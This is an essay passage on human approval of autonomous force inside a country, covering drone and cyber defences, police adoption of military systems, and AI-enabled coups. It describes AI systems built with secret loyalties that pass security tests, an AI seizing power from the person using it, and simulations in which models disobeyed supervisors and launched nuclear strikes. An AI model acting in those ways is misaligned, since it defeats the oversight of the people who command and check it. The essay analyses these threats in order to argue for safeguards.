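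### Attacks that are fast and domestic

The hardest case for keeping human approval of force at home is a drone attack launched inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia and damaged bombers at several air bases. A group could attack a full stadium the same way. With 50 drones in the air, nobody could approve each shot at them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that drone swarms currently cost much less to build and operate than to defend against.

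An automatic defence seems justified here, even though the attack is domestic and the attackers may be citizens. The target is a machine, and officials can approve the defence in advance for one stadium, one afternoon and one kind of target. They would still have to keep rescue helicopters out of the area and accept that a falling drone could hurt someone. Finding the people who launched the drones takes hours or days, so the police can get approval for that in the ordinary way.

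Automatic force is therefore easiest to defend when it destroys an unoccupied machine and there is no time for a person to decide. These conditions matter more than whether the force is foreign or domestic, but domestic force against a person rarely meets either of them. A hijacked airliner is a difficult intermediate case, because there is little time to decide and shooting it down would kill the passengers. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff had about nine minutes between learning of the first hijacking and the crash, which was very little time to decide whether to kill the people on board, but enough for a person to make the decision.

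A fast cyberattack can leave no time for approval, but officials can usually reverse an automatic defence afterwards. An automatic counterattack is riskier because attackers often work through other people's computers, and it might disable one that belongs to a local clinic.

A defence that could disconnect a whole city would be even more dangerous. Officials could use it to stop protesters from communicating, as Iran did when it cut off the internet in January 2026. To limit that danger, the system could isolate single networks automatically but require a person's approval to disconnect anything larger.

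### Three ways the removal could spread

A government does not need a valid argument to remove human approval at home. It could happen gradually, through decisions that each seem minor.

Police could later buy the same system that an army bought to fire without human approval. The requirement for approval may be only a software setting, which an official or a supplier could change without replacing any hardware. The armoured vehicles that American police got from Iraq and Afghanistan are good evidence that equipment spreads this way. Police also find new uses for equipment they already have. In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers.

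In the Dallas case, a person operated the robot and the police had negotiated with the gunman for hours, so the case is not evidence that human approval disappears when a machine is put to a new use. In 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, again with a person in control, but reversed the decision a week later after public protest. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* predicts that autonomous weapons will spread from war to policing and border control, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

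If a rule forbade automatic force against citizens but allowed it against enemy fighters, officials could evade it by reclassifying citizens as foreign-directed fighters. Governments have often relabelled dissenters in this way, as Argentina's junta did when it treated union members as part of an enemy army. There is no well-documented case of a government relabelling citizens so that an autonomous weapon could attack them.

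Automation would make it more dangerous to falsely label citizens as enemies. A soldier ordered to attack an enemy cell can see that the building is full of students, but a machine that takes its targets from a list may not check whether the list is correct. Changing one entry could also affect every weapon that uses the list.

The label has less effect under international law than officials might want. Under General Comment 37, policing rules still govern force at peaceful assemblies during an armed conflict. Civilians at an assembly lose their protection from lethal attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Following a foreign agent's instructions to join a march would not count as taking part. But these rules protect people only if someone applies them before the weapon fires.

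Officials might allow automatic force only during an emergency. But if the emergency is a rival's ability to launch missiles, rather than a missile warning that lasts a minute, it can last for decades, and automatic force becomes the normal arrangement. Egypt, Syria and Taiwan each kept emergency powers for decades, which is strong evidence that such an emergency could last, although none of those governments had autonomous weapons to use under it.

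Officials could prevent this by limiting automatic force to a particular attack and a short period. A stadium's drone defence might switch itself off after three hours unless a named officer decided to renew it. If the defence stayed on all year, investigators would know who had renewed it.

The danger increases if a government combines these routes. Suppose a city's police have military drones, the law lets drones fire at foreign agents during an emergency, and the emergency has lasted ten years. An official could then expose a group of citizens to automatic attack by reclassifying them as foreign agents, without asking the legislature for new power.

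### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons in policing partly because machines cannot read people well. A machine might misunderstand a tone of voice or a facial expression, and people might act strangely because they are facing a machine. The organization thinks it unlikely that machines will ever interpret people as well as humans do. That prediction is a weak basis for a permanent rule, because AI systems have improved quickly at many tasks. A stronger objection applies even if the machines become excellent, because a ruler needs fewer people to use force against citizens as the machines improve.

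*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how security forces restrain the governments that command them. A government that abuses its soldiers' families and neighbours risks a coup, or may have nobody to defend it against one. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In Seoul in 2024, a few officers' delays helped the National Assembly meet and vote. An automated force could remove both restraints.

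Requiring many people to carry out an order can make it more likely that someone will refuse. Suppose an attack on a parliament needs ten units, and each commander independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If identical copies of one AI model run all ten units, and they all respond to the order in the same way, the chance is 10 per cent, assuming the model is as likely to refuse as each commander.

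Real commanders share training and fear the same punishments, so their decisions are not independent and 65 per cent is too high. A ruler may also need only one loyal unit. But the comparison shows that an automated army could be less likely to produce any refusal, even if each machine is as likely to refuse as the officer it replaces.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could use advanced AI to seize power:

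- *Open loyalty.* A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into military systems, which pass their security tests and later act on that person's behalf.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

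The claim that enemies act at machine speed could give a head of state a respectable reason to replace soldiers who might refuse orders. It could also help a system with a hidden loyalty, because removing human approval removes the person who might notice that the system's targets make no sense. The claim matters less to exclusive access, which depends on who can use the technology.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example of the attack on parliament, using three suppliers whose systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing would raise the chance of at least one refusal from 10 to about 27 per cent. They also want developers to set rules against using AI for coups and to check their systems for secret loyalties. No coup of this kind has happened, and the most extreme versions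 require AI and robots that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do. The argument is a reason to plan ahead, but it isn't evidence that such a coup is close.

### Rulers who no longer need citizens

A ruler with a loyal automated army might still need people to work and pay taxes, and that need has historically given people bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this bargaining power too. If machines did most of the work, the government could tax the companies that own the machines and would lose less by neglecting everyone else. They compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which have tended to give their people less say.

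The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. One reason is that its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. A country with strong courts and competitive elections might therefore keep them even if machines did most of the work. But its citizens would be less able to defend those institutions, because a strike has little effect if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

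This change could happen without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper, gives them more control and helps them keep up with rival states. Elections might continue while politicians depended on AI to advise them and carry out the law. The result would resemble Lasswell's revised garrison state, except that the specialists on violence could be machines.

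Losing soldiers who can refuse orders would be more dangerous if citizens had also lost their bargaining power as workers. Workers without bargaining power can still protest if soldiers hesitate to shoot them. Soldiers replaced by machines still have some protection if the state needs their labour elsewhere. A government that needed neither soldiers nor workers could ignore both at much less risk to itself.

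### Dependence on people, records and losing a war

Automated forces would still depend on people to repair drones, supply electricity and update software, and any of these people could refuse. This is a good reply to predictions that a ruler could soon do without human support altogether. But a ruler can select a few hundred technicians more carefully than a few hundred thousand soldiers. A technician's refusal may also take days to have an effect, while a soldier's can stop a shot immediately.

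The ruler also has to trust the machines. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who uses AI to seize power could make it easy for the AI to take power itself, because people would be poorly placed to control it during the seizure. Fujimoto and Benz report simulations in which AI models disobeyed their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes. Simulations are weak evidence about real weapons, but a cautious ruler might still want people to approve the software's use of force. A ruler who expected to lose power within days might risk going without that approval.

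Engineers could also design machines to refuse unlawful orders. A drone that would never fire on a parliament might be more dependable than a conscript, who may obey out of fear for himself or his family. Its value as a check would depend on who could change its instructions. If the president's office could remove the restriction with a software update, the restriction would bind the president only as long as he chose to keep it. Requiring a legislature or court to approve any such update would restore a human check, though it would be slow.

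Machines may keep better records than soldiers do, but that is no reason to remove human approval, since a system can log every order, target and shot and still require a person's approval. Reliable logs would make denials like those of Argentina's junta harder to sustain and would help investigators establish who gave an order. General Comment 37 requires police to record all uses of force at assemblies. However, the government might control the logs, and Human Rights Watch warns that courts may be unable to hold an operator criminally responsible for something a machine did unpredictably, for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

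The most serious objection to requiring human approval is that a state that loses a war may lose its freedoms too. Madison made a similar point about countries that refuse to arm. Keeping human approval would be of little use if an occupying army then abolished elections. This argument supports fast defences against missiles and drones, but it supports automatic force against protesters only if giving up that force would make defeat more likely.

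A government short of soldiers might argue for letting machines police its cities without human approval, so that the soldiers could go to the front. This argument is about saving labour rather than time, and approving force takes very little labour. At a six-hour protest, a few officials could review every use of force while machines did the patrolling. Sending those officials to the front would add almost nothing to the army.

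Automation can also help the enemy it is meant to stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas bombing an army only destroys it. If foreign hackers took over a city's armed police drones, a requirement for human approval might be the last thing preventing the drones from firing.
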